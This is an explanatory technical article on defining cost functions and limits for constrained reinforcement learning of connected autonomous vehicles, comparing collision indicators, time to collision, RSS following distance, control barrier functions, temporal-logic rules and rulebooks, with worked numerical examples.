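# Safety constraints for connected autonomous vehicles: specifying costs for individual and joint traffic safety

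## Connected autonomous vehicles, learned policies and cost limits

A connected autonomous vehicle is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment, usually including its position and speed and often its intended route. Many research groups now use a learned policy to drive such vehicles. The policy is a rule that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next, and a computer learns it by trial and error in simulation. Training favours policies that earn a high reward for making progress. For safety, engineers can add a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe behaviour, and require it to stay below a limit. Whether a policy that meets the limit is safe depends on how well the engineers define the cost and choose the limit.

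### What the vehicles share and how a policy learns

The simplest message a connected vehicle sends is a basic safety message. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios*, list its contents as velocity, position, heading and yaw rate (how fast the vehicle is turning). In their set-up, nearby vehicles also share what their cameras and laser scanners have detected, and roadside radar broadcasts the speed and location of vehicles in the area. The radar data matters most for vehicles that send nothing themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, go further and let a roadside unit with a bird's-eye view coordinate up to three vehicles, because an intersection without signals has blind spots that no single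 vehicle can see into.

Studies differ in how much information vehicles exchange and how reliably they exchange it. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) have each vehicle broadcast its state, route and vehicle parameters every 0.1 s. They assume that every controlled vehicle takes part and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. Zhang and colleagues include unconnected vehicles, one of which runs a red light or brakes hard without warning.

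Reinforcement learning trains the policy, which is typically a neural network. The network drives in a simulator, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to good scores more likely. Xu and colleagues' network outputs a target speed and steering angle. Zhang and colleagues' network chooses from a short list: keep lane and speed, change lane left or right, brake, or apply one of several levels of throttle. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually do this training mostly or entirely in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. The network makes many mistakes as it learns, and one pre-training run by Xu and colleagues has 500 rounds of 128 steps in 32 parallel copies of the simulator, about two million steps, or 57 hours of simulated traffic.

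As an example, four connected vehicles, numbered 1 to 4, approach a crossing without traffic lights, together with one unconnected vehicle, which sends no messages and does not follow the learned policy. Time runs in steps of 0.1 s. An episode, which is one simulated drive from start to end, lasts 20 s here, so each connected vehicle acts 200 times. The five vehicles form ten pairs that could collide, four of which include the unconnected vehicle. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers 1.4 m per step. Braking at 6 m/s², the hardest that Xu and colleagues permit in their simulations, it needs 16 m and 23 steps to stop. The action that makes a collision unavoidable can therefore come two seconds before the impact.

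### Reward, cost and the limit for one vehicle

The reward is a number that the vehicle receives at each step for doing its job, such as for each metre of progress along its route. The cost is a separate number, also given at each step, for unsafe behaviour. In the simplest version, it is 1 at the step of a collision and 0 otherwise. Training uses the total of each number over an episode, averaged over many episodes because traffic varies and the policy may act partly at random.

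Most formulations discount later amounts before adding them up. An amount that arrives $t$ steps from the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. With steps of 0.1 s, that halves the weight of an event roughly every 7 s, so an event at the end of a 20 s episode counts for 0.13 of the same event at the start. Discounting helps the learning algorithm, but it does not obviously reflect what people want. Knox, Allievi and colleagues note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that the usual advice for tasks with a definite end is to leave discounting out of the problem statement, although nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discounted in practice.

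The standard model that puts these pieces together is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state of the traffic depends only on the present state and action, with no memory of how the traffic got there. Writing $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $r$ for the reward, $c$ for the cost and $d$ for the cost limit, the problem for a policy $\pi$ is

$$
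\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .
$$

The solution is the policy with the highest discounted reward among those whose discounted cost, summed over a drive and averaged over many drives, is at most $d$. If an episode ends after 200 steps, both sums cover only those steps. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy feasible when it meets every limit. A limit can also be a minimum, as it is for Zhang and colleagues, who call the distance to the nearest vehicle a cost.

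Because the formula limits the average cost, a collision cost of 1 and a limit of 0.01 allow the vehicle to collide in one episode out of a hundred without discounting. At 20 s an episode, that is one collision in about 33 minutes of driving through crossings. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ loosens the limit further. If every collision happens 15 s into the episode, each one counts for only 0.22, and the policy meets the limit while colliding in one episode out of 22.

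### From one vehicle to several

With four learned policies on the road, the result of an action depends on what the other three vehicles do. The model for this case is the constrained Markov game, which *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000, a year after Altman's treatment of the single-agent model. In the version of Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, all vehicles share one reward $R$, while each vehicle $i$ has its own list of costs $C^i_j$ and limits $d^i_j$:

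$$
\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^n_t)\Big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C^i_j(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le d^i_j
\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j .
$$

In words, the problem is to find the set of policies, one per vehicle, that earns the highest shared reward while keeping each vehicle's costs within their respective limits. Four vehicles with two costs each have eight limits, and breaking any one of them rules out the whole set. The definition doesn't require a shared reward, and other versions give each vehicle its own reward or let the vehicles compete.

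In this formula, the cost of vehicle 1 at a given step depends on the state of all the traffic but only on vehicle 1's own action. The other vehicles' actions affect its later costs, through the next state. Gu, Kuba and colleagues argue that this is realistic, using the example of a car that runs a red light. Nobody else may be in danger at that instant, but the disturbed traffic can become hazardous soon after. They treat the vehicles together because two cars can each enter an unprotected junction, acting sensibly on what they know, and still collide. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) uses a more direct form, in which a single constraint may depend on the states of several agents. A minimum gap between vehicles 1 and 2 would be such a constraint.

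### A limit or a price

Instead of setting a cost limit, an engineer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. Much driving research has done this with a collision penalty, which *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as set by hand by the designer. Such a penalty determines how much each unsafe event lowers the reward but, unlike a limit, doesn't cap the total amount of harm.

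Suppose a completed trip scores 100, half a trip scores 50, and a collision subtracts 40. Driving away and crashing halfway then scores 10, while staying parked scores 0, so the crash ranks above the parked car. Knox and colleagues made this comparison for published driving reward functions and found that seven of the nine with enough detail scored the crash higher. Raising the penalty to 150 corrects the ranking, but a policy that crashes on every second trip still breaks even with staying parked. Moving the break-even point to one crash in 100,000 trips would require a penalty of about ten million. Knox and colleagues also calculated break-even points for the nine reward functions, and in every case the crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies. The papers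 date from 2021 or earlier.

For some problems, choosing a better penalty weight would fix this. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that when the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), a correct weight exists, and minimising the penalised sum with that weight recovers the constrained solution. But finding the weight usually takes repeated full training runs, and neural networks rarely give convex problems. Without convexity, there may be no correct weight. The paper's example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is $x = \pi/6$. No weight $c$ gives this solution if we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise $\cos x + c\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, the minimum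 is at $x = 0$, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

Ramirez and colleagues also tried a small classification task in which an average probability had to reach 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. A method built around the limit reached it for 15 of 20 settings on the same grid. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a working weight, and that a penalty is better where no clear threshold exists, as may be true of passenger comfort in driving. Their other argument, about accountability, seems stronger for traffic. Raising a collision limit visibly relaxes a safety requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like software tuning.

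The contrast is less clean than it looks, because the usual way of solving the constrained problem turns the limit back into a price. The method, named after Lagrange, trains the policy on the combined score

$$
r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t),
$$

where $\lambda$, the multiplier, is a weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls when it has room to spare. Tessler (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, describes the result plainly as a penalty signal inside the reward. Ramirez and colleagues concede the kinship as well: freeze the multiplier and the method is fixed penalisation again. At any given moment of training, then, the policy is learning under a price. What changes is who has to know the price. The designer writes down an amount of harm, the algorithm searches for a price that produces it, and anybody can compare the trained policy's average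 cost with the stated amount afterwards.

A very small cost limit is hard to learn. A pre-training run like that of Xu and colleagues has two million steps, or about 10,000 episodes of 20 s. A policy that already met a limit of one collision in 100,000 episodes would most likely complete such a run without a collision, so the run would provide no data on collisions for adjusting the multiplier. Not all work in the field uses cost limits. Xu and colleagues put a safety term in the reward and leave the guarantee to a safety filter, a run-time check that replaces or adjusts any action that would break a safety condition.

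### Shared training, local driving

A vehicle at the crossing has less information than the simulator, so most work on connected vehicles uses centralised training with decentralised execution. The policy network takes in only the information its own vehicle will have on the road. Training also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and Zhang and colleagues add a third that does the same for cost. These two extra networks may take in the positions and actions of all the vehicles, because engineers discard them after training and each vehicle then drives on its policy alone.

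While vehicle 1 learns to yield to vehicle 2, vehicle 2 is learning too, so the traffic around vehicle 1 changes during training. A critic that receives every vehicle's actions can distinguish changes in the other vehicles' behaviour from the effects of vehicle 1's own actions.

In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, each vehicle acts alone, but its local observation includes whatever neighbours and roadside equipment have sent. The policy therefore depends on the communication link. If the simulator delivered every message on time, the policy was not trained on late or missing messages, and its average cost in training is no evidence about how it will behave when they occur at a real crossing.

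To get the four vehicles through the crossing safely, an engineer first defines costs for each vehicle and for the traffic as a whole, and sets a limit on each cost. The engineer then trains the policy, adds a run-time check on its actions, and tests it in simulation and on roads. The costs come first because training can only limit what they measure. If they measure only collisions, a policy that misses the unconnected vehicle by ten centimetres in every episode has a cost of zero.

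## Writing the cost for a single vehicle

Engineers can assign a cost to dangerous situations as well as to crashes. The cost can rise when a vehicle gets close to another, when the two approach each other quickly, or when too little road remains to brake. Raising the cost earlier provides more training signal, but it also requires more assumptions about what the other vehicles will do.

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 12 m behind another car driving at 13 m/s in the same lane. The car satisfies both a 10 m threshold on distance and a 3 s threshold on time to collision. But the minimum following distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of careful driving, is about 29 m, so by that measure the car is much too close.

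### Collisions, gaps and time to collision

The collision indicator, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, has the advantage of measuring the harm itself. Knox and colleagues cite two standard textbooks that advise designers to score outcomes and let the learner work out how to achieve them. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed instead rewarded habits, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Every cost that rises before a crash carries some risk of discouraging safe actions in this way, because it penalises a sign of danger.

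The collision indicator provides little training signal once crashes are rare. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives such sparse cost signals as the main reason why constrained training often fails to reach zero violations. The indicator also assigns the same cost to a scrape and a fatal crash. For collisions with people, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests using the kinetic energy transferred to the body. A car that can no longer avoid the crash can then still lower its cost by braking. Energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the impact speed cuts the cost to roughly a quarter.

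A distance threshold reacts before contact. With $d$ for the gap and $d_0$ for the threshold, the cost is

$$
c = 1 \ \text{ if } d < d_0, \qquad c = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}
$$

The formula leaves out speed. Ten metres is far more than a car needs in a stationary queue, but a car travelling at 30 m/s covers that distance in a third of a second.

Time to collision brings in speed by dividing the gap by the rate at which it closes. With $v_r$ for the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ for that of the front car,

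$$
\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f} \quad \text{when } v_r > v_f .
$$

In the scene, the time to collision is 12 m divided by 2 m/s, or 6 s. This assumes that both cars hold their speeds. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does nothing, the time to collision drops from 6 s to 0.6 s within one second. It passes the 3 s threshold about 0.2 s after the braking starts. By then, a rear car that can brake at only 4 m/s² already cannot stop in time.

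When the speeds are equal, the gap doesn't close, so the cost is zero at any distance. A policy can therefore keep the car 2 m behind a lorry at motorway speed at zero cost. Knox and colleagues describe a check for such loopholes, in which the designer scores a drive as it happened, then scores the same drive with only the bad behaviour removed. If the worse drive scores better, the designer has probably left a loophole. Here, following at 2 m and at 40 m cost the same, so the choice depends on the reward, which may be higher for the closer car if it gets through the next junction sooner.

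### The RSS following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wrote formulas for one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For two cars in a lane, the rear car must leave enough room to avoid a collision if the front car brakes hard without warning.

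The calculation takes the worst case within stated bounds. The front car brakes at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ until it stops. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it reacts, and may be accelerating at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ in the meantime. It then brakes at no less than $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. The smallest safe gap is

$$
d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}} \right]_+ ,
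$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before reacting, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance. The proof rests on the front car braking harder than the rear car. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, states this case as a theorem, with a second theorem for cars driving towards each other.

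For this scene, the assumed values are a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The four terms are 7.5, 0.25, 32 and 10.6 m, which give a safe gap of 29.2 m. The actual gap is 17 m shorter. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car about 1.6 s later at nearly 12 m/s, when the front car has almost stopped.

Much of the 29 m comes from the assumption that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front car. If it also brakes at 8 m/s² and holds its speed during the response time, it stops with 1 m to spare, so the same 12 m gap is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of parameters trades soundness against usefulness. If the front car's braking is assumed to be unlimited, the formula treats every car ahead as standing still, which would require 40 m in the scene and make normal traffic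 impossible. They want regulators to set the values. Until then, a developer can lower the measured cost by assuming that its car brakes harder, without changing how the car drives.

The formula doesn't apply directly at a crossing, because the cars don't share a lane. There, RSS counts a car without priority as safe if it could accelerate for the response time, then brake, and still stop outside the other car's route. With the values above, a car at 15 m/s passes this test only if it is at least 40 m from the conflict area. If the car had to assume that a vehicle hidden behind a building might be approaching at any speed, it could never pull out, so RSS lets it assume an upper bound on the hidden vehicle's speed. At the example crossing, messages replace that assumption for the four connected vehicles, but not for the unconnected one.

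### A condition on the action

The costs so far depend on where the vehicles are and how fast they move. A control barrier function also makes it possible to charge for the action that the vehicle is about to take. It is a safety margin for which some permitted action always keeps the margin from falling below zero. The bare gap fails this definition, because at 10 cm and a closing speed of 2 m/s no car can brake in time. If the front car holds its speed and the rear car can brake at up to $b$, a margin that works while the rear car is faster is

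$$
h = d - \frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2b} .
$$

The second term is the distance the rear car loses while braking down to the front car's speed. In the scene, with $b = 4$ m/s², it is 0.5 m, so $h$ is 11.5 m. The barrier condition then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$
\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0 .
$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the margin under the chosen action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows the margin to fall quickly while it is large, but not to fall at all once it reaches zero. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ per second, the rear car in the scene may lose up to 5.75 m of margin per second and is losing 2 m, so it satisfies the condition. At the same speeds, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more if the gap is 3.5 m, and at the full 4 m/s² if the gap is 0.5 m. A cost can be the amount by which an action breaks the condition, which lets the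 learning algorithm identify the action at fault at the step where the vehicle took it.

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory, including for vehicles with limited braking and steering. The safety guarantee holds only for the behaviour that the margin assumes. If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², the margin must compare full stopping distances, which changes it from 11.5 m to minus 5.6 m in the scene. This is the RSS calculation without the response time. A steep $\alpha$ lets a vehicle approach fast and brake at the last moment.

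The measures also disagree in other situations. In the table, "yes" means the vehicle incurs a cost. RSS uses the parameters above, and the barrier margin assumes the front car holds its speed.

| Situation | Gap under 10 m | Time to collision under 3 s | Gap under RSS distance | Barrier margin below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 12 m behind a car at 13 m/s | no | no (6 s) | yes (29 m needed) | no |
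| Both at 13 m/s, 5 m apart | yes | no | yes (21 m needed) | no |
| Both at 30 m/s, 12 m apart | no | no | yes (79 m needed) | no |
| 20 m/s, 12 m behind a car at 5 m/s | no | yes (0.8 s) | yes (64 m needed) | yes |
| Stopped, 1 m behind a stopped car | yes | no | no (0.4 m needed) | no |

The distance threshold assigns a cost to the harmless queue but none to the car that will crash in 0.8 s unless somebody reacts. RSS handles both cases correctly, but it requires gaps that few drivers keep. At 30 m/s, the required gap is 79 m, or more than two and a half seconds of travel.

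### Traffic rules with a score

Some duties involve time as well as distance, such as restoring a safe gap soon after another car has cut in. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, defines the logic's basic unit as a statement of the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the traffic state at time $t$ and $f$ returns a number. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" build rules from these statements.

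Each rule gets a score, its robustness $\rho$. For the two most common operators, over a stated interval of time,

$$
\rho(\text{always } f \ge 0) = \min_t f(x(t)), \qquad
\rho(\text{eventually } f \ge 0) = \max_t f(x(t)) .
$$

*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that a positive score $\rho$ means the vehicle kept the rule. A negative score gives the size of the breach. A natural cost is $\max(0, -\rho)$. With a speed limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car in the scene scores $-1.1$ m/s, so its cost is 1.1 m/s.

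For following distance, the score depends on the choice of operator. Under "always keep the RSS distance", the car scores minus 17.2 m or worse. Under "regain the RSS distance within 3 s", the score depends on what the car does next. Suppose it brakes at 2 m/s² while the front car holds its speed. The gap is large enough after 2.1 s and exceeds the requirement by 8.3 m after 3 s, so the car scores plus 8.3 m and incurs no cost. The second rule is fairer to a driver behind a car that has just cut in, but it assigns no cost to the first two seconds or so, when hard braking by the front car could cause a crash.

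The graded score improves on a yes-or-no rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a rule can't allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. But robustness under "always" reflects only the worst moment, so one second at 60 km/h scores the same as one minute. Censi and colleagues score a speeding rule by the time spent over the limit, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess, and both versions penalize the longer violation more.

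Robustness is hard to use directly as a cost because it is computed over a stretch of driving, while a constrained Markov decision process adds up costs that depend on the present state and action. To assign a cost to a time limit such as "within 3 s", the engineer has to add a timer to the state or wait until the 3 s are over before computing the cost. Units also cause trouble when a rule joins two requirements with "and". The rule's robustness is the smaller of the two scores, so a shortfall of 1 m/s counts the same as a shortfall of 1 m unless the engineer rescales them.

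### Standing still and crashing early

A stationary car has a low cost on nearly every measure. It doesn't hit or approach anyone, and it needs an RSS gap of 0.4 m. If it has stopped in the middle of a junction, it endangers other road users, although its own costs don't include that danger. The reward for progress normally favors moving, but only among policies that meet the cost limit. If a policy still in training can meet the limit only by staying still, it may learn to do that. Knox and colleagues discuss the same problem with large collision penalties and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or gradually raising the collision weight to its true value.

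Another remedy is to treat obstructing traffic as a separate violation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rule that a vehicle must drive fast enough not to impede traffic. The engineer has to write exceptions to such a rule, because stopping for a pedestrian also impedes traffic.

A less obvious loophole appears when the simulator ends the episode at a collision, because a car can then lower its total cost by crashing. Suppose each step spent too close to another vehicle costs 1, and so does a crash. At ten steps per second, a car that tailgates for 15 s accumulates a cost of 150, while one that tailgates for one second and then crashes accumulates only 11. A separate limit on collisions closes this loophole. Separate limits also help when several costs measure the same danger, since adding up a distance cost, a time cost and a collision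 cost counts the same event three times.

### Three safety terms compared at an intersection

Comparing these measures on the same task is useful because their formulas alone don't show how well a policy learns from them. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) compares distance, time to collision and a barrier condition at a simulated multi-lane, four-way intersection. Each measure is used as a penalty in the reward, with no cost limit, so the experiment shows which one helps learning but doesn't test whether a policy can stay within a limit.

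Vehicles entered from four sides and turned left, turned right or went straight on. After a collision, the simulator put the vehicles involved back at a random entry. All three versions used the same learning algorithm and the same reward for progress. For each pair of vehicles, the penalty rose in a straight line from 0 to a maximum of 1:

$$
\text{distance: } \frac{d_0-d}{d_0}, \qquad
\text{time: } \frac{t_0-\mathrm{TTC}}{t_0}, \qquad
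\text{barrier: } \frac{-\psi}{\psi_0},
$$

where $d_0$, $t_0$ and $\psi_0$ are thresholds that the designer must tune, and $\psi$ is the amount by which the vehicles' actions satisfy the barrier condition. Values below 0 count as 0. The simulator calculates $\psi$ from the actions of both vehicles, so if one yields, the other's penalty also falls. Each version added a similar penalty for nearing the road edges, and the distance and time versions needed a second threshold for it.

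In a 60 s test, each exit from the intersection scored 1 and each collision scored minus 1, with a small deduction for harsh driving. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how strongly a barrier-based safety filter would have corrected the actions, without applying the corrections.

| Safety term | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation over settings | Best score | Filter correction at best setting |
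|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier term's clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning. It scored well at every threshold tried, from 0.04 to 0.20, while the other two often scored below zero. With good tuning, time to collision came within 0.8 points of the barrier term. The averages depend on which settings the researchers tested. Each method's best score used at least one threshold at the end of its tested range, so a wider search might change the best scores. The last column favours the barrier term because the filter tests for the same kind of condition that this term rewarded.

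The score doesn't separate safety from throughput, since ten exits with two collisions score the same as eight exits with none. The vehicles were also small models, with a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², they stop within 10 cm and two time steps, while a full-size car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 19 m to stop, even braking at 6 m/s². Early warning matters much more for full-size cars, so the ranking of the three terms could differ for them.

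The weights in the reward can also favour taking a risk. A vehicle receives up to 0.1 per step for driving at full speed. The reward averages the penalties over all other vehicles and then divides by three, so with five vehicles the largest possible penalty for endangering one of them is 0.083. A vehicle can therefore gain more in that step by driving on than it loses by endangering another vehicle. Training adds no separate penalty for a crash, although the vehicle loses its place and starts again. The trained policies evidently still learned to yield.

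### Crashes that another driver caused

At the example crossing, the unconnected vehicle can run into a connected one that is not at fault. If the cost counts every collision, the average includes crashes that no policy could prevent. If such crashes happen in one episode out of 500, the policy cannot meet a limit of one collision in 1,000 episodes, and training will push it towards avoiding the crossing altogether. Counting only the crashes that the vehicle caused solves this problem, but it also removes any incentive to brake for somebody who runs a red light.

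When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires each vehicle to respond in a prescribed way, such as by braking at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or more after the response time. A vehicle that fails to do so is responsible for the crash. A car that cuts in too closely is normally at fault, because it was required to stop moving sideways. The car behind must still brake or swerve if it can avoid the crash without causing another one. An engineer who follows this approach would assign the rear car a cost for failing to respond, not for the short gap that the other driver created. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also claim that no collisions would occur if every vehicle complied, which is a claim about the traffic as a whole.

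Sometimes nobody is responsible for a crash. In one of their examples, a car follows another at a safe distance, the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance too, and the leader broke the rules but wasn't part of the crash. A cost based purely on fault could therefore be zero for everyone.

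Censi and colleagues keep both kinds of collision but give avoiding crashes that are the car's fault priority over avoiding crashes caused by others. They tested this ranking in a planning experiment with a car travelling at 9.5 m/s and two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards it at 1 m/s. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² and needed 12.9 m to stop, so a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted the same, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. With fault ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which made the impact harder. That may be defensible in court, but a designer who cares mainly about injuries would want to rank impact speed first.

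### Ranking rules that conflict

The fault ranking is one case of a more general method, the rulebook, which Censi and colleagues define as a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives an outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse breaches. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less severely. The order can be partial, so the developer can leave two rules unranked relative to each other and rank them later.

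In one example, a car passed a stationary vehicle under ranked rules. One rule penalised any shortfall in clearance, $\max(0, C_0 - l)$, where $l$ is the sideways distance and $C_0$ the desired minimum. Another penalised crossing the lane boundary. The car crossed the boundary to leave more room when clearance was ranked first, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping was.

Under a strict ranking, lower rules matter only when the higher scores are equal, so one centimetre of missing clearance outweighs any amount of line crossing. The threshold $C_0$ makes such ties common, because every path with enough clearance scores exactly zero. Without it, the planner would keep moving away from the parked car to gain another centimetre, whatever the lane rule required. Rules on the same level can be combined in a weighted sum, but then the choice of weights matters again. In a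 lane-change experiment, Censi and colleagues found that changing the weight on turning changed the path the planner chose.

Cost limits have no such order. If no policy meets them all, the constrained problem has no solution and provides no basis for choosing which limit to relax. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the notion of an infeasible problem, because a car must still act when every outcome is bad. An engineer can combine the two approaches by finding the lowest achievable value of the most important cost, fixing it as a limit, and then repeating the process for the next cost, with a separate round of training for each priority level.

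Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, where the rulebooks in the production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top, regard the order of the other groups as open to debate, and argue that public discussion and regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict ranking with temporal-logic rules, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to outcomes that the planner can't predict with certainty.

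### Costs learned from driving data

Some numbers in these formulas have no obvious source. For example, physics doesn't determine how much room to leave when passing a parked van, and the usual distance differs between cities. Censi and colleagues propose learning such values, including $C_0$, and some of the priorities among less critical rules from recorded driving, which could make a vehicle behave more as local drivers expect. They keep the safety rules fixed at the top of the ranking and argue that bad data therefore can't compromise safety, but this holds only if the fixed rules cover near misses as well as collisions.

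Human driving is also a poor guide to rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 m/s, braking at 10 m/s², needs 45 m to stop, and observe that motorway drivers commonly follow the car in front at much shorter distances. A cost fitted to those drivers would treat the short gap as normal, because it almost never ends in a crash. Recorded driving can therefore show what people tolerate, but it contains little data on what happens when the car in front stops dead.

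Hu and colleagues learn a cost from simulated experience instead. They train several copies of a network to predict the next traffic state and its cost, and combine the prediction with its uncertainty in a risk score:

$$
f(s,a) = \beta\,\hat c(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma(s,a) .
$$

The predicted cost $\hat c$ and the uncertainty $\hat\sigma$ both range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight in the score. The uncertainty covers the randomness of the traffic and the disagreement between the networks, and it increases with the difference in speed between the vehicle and its neighbours. Unlike the penalties of Xu and Alrifaee, this score has a limit, and training must keep its average a few steps ahead at or below that limit. The score rises before anything has gone wrong, so its signal is less sparse than that of the collision indicator. However, the policy can lower its score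 by choosing a familiar manoeuvre with a higher predicted cost. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a manoeuvre with a predicted cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with a predicted cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 0.35. A limit of 0.2 on this score also does not correspond to any particular number of crashes.

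## Choosing what to limit and setting the limit

A cost assigns a number to each step of a drive. To turn those numbers into a safety requirement, an engineer has to decide how to combine them, within one episode and across many, and how large the result may be.

Two hypothetical policies each drive 100 episodes of 200 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step on which the gap to another vehicle is under 10 m. Policy A breaks the rule for one step in every episode, when the gap falls to 9.5 m. Policy B breaks it in only two episodes, but for 50 steps (5 s) in each, and the gap falls to 4 m. Both policies have 100 violating steps in 100 episodes, so both meet a limit of 1 on the average cost per episode, although they differ in the share of episodes with a violation and in the smallest gap.

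| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Average discounted cost, if violations start after 10 s | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 2% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Largest shortfall in the gap | 0.5 m | 6 m |
| Rule kept at every step | no | no |

Policy B is probably more dangerous than policy A, because 5 s at such short range leaves little room for error by anyone. Yet policy B scores better on both the discounted average and the share of episodes with a violation.

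### Sums and averages

The usual limit applies to the expected discounted sum. Leaving out the discount gives the expected cost per episode:

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}c_t\Big]\le d .
$$

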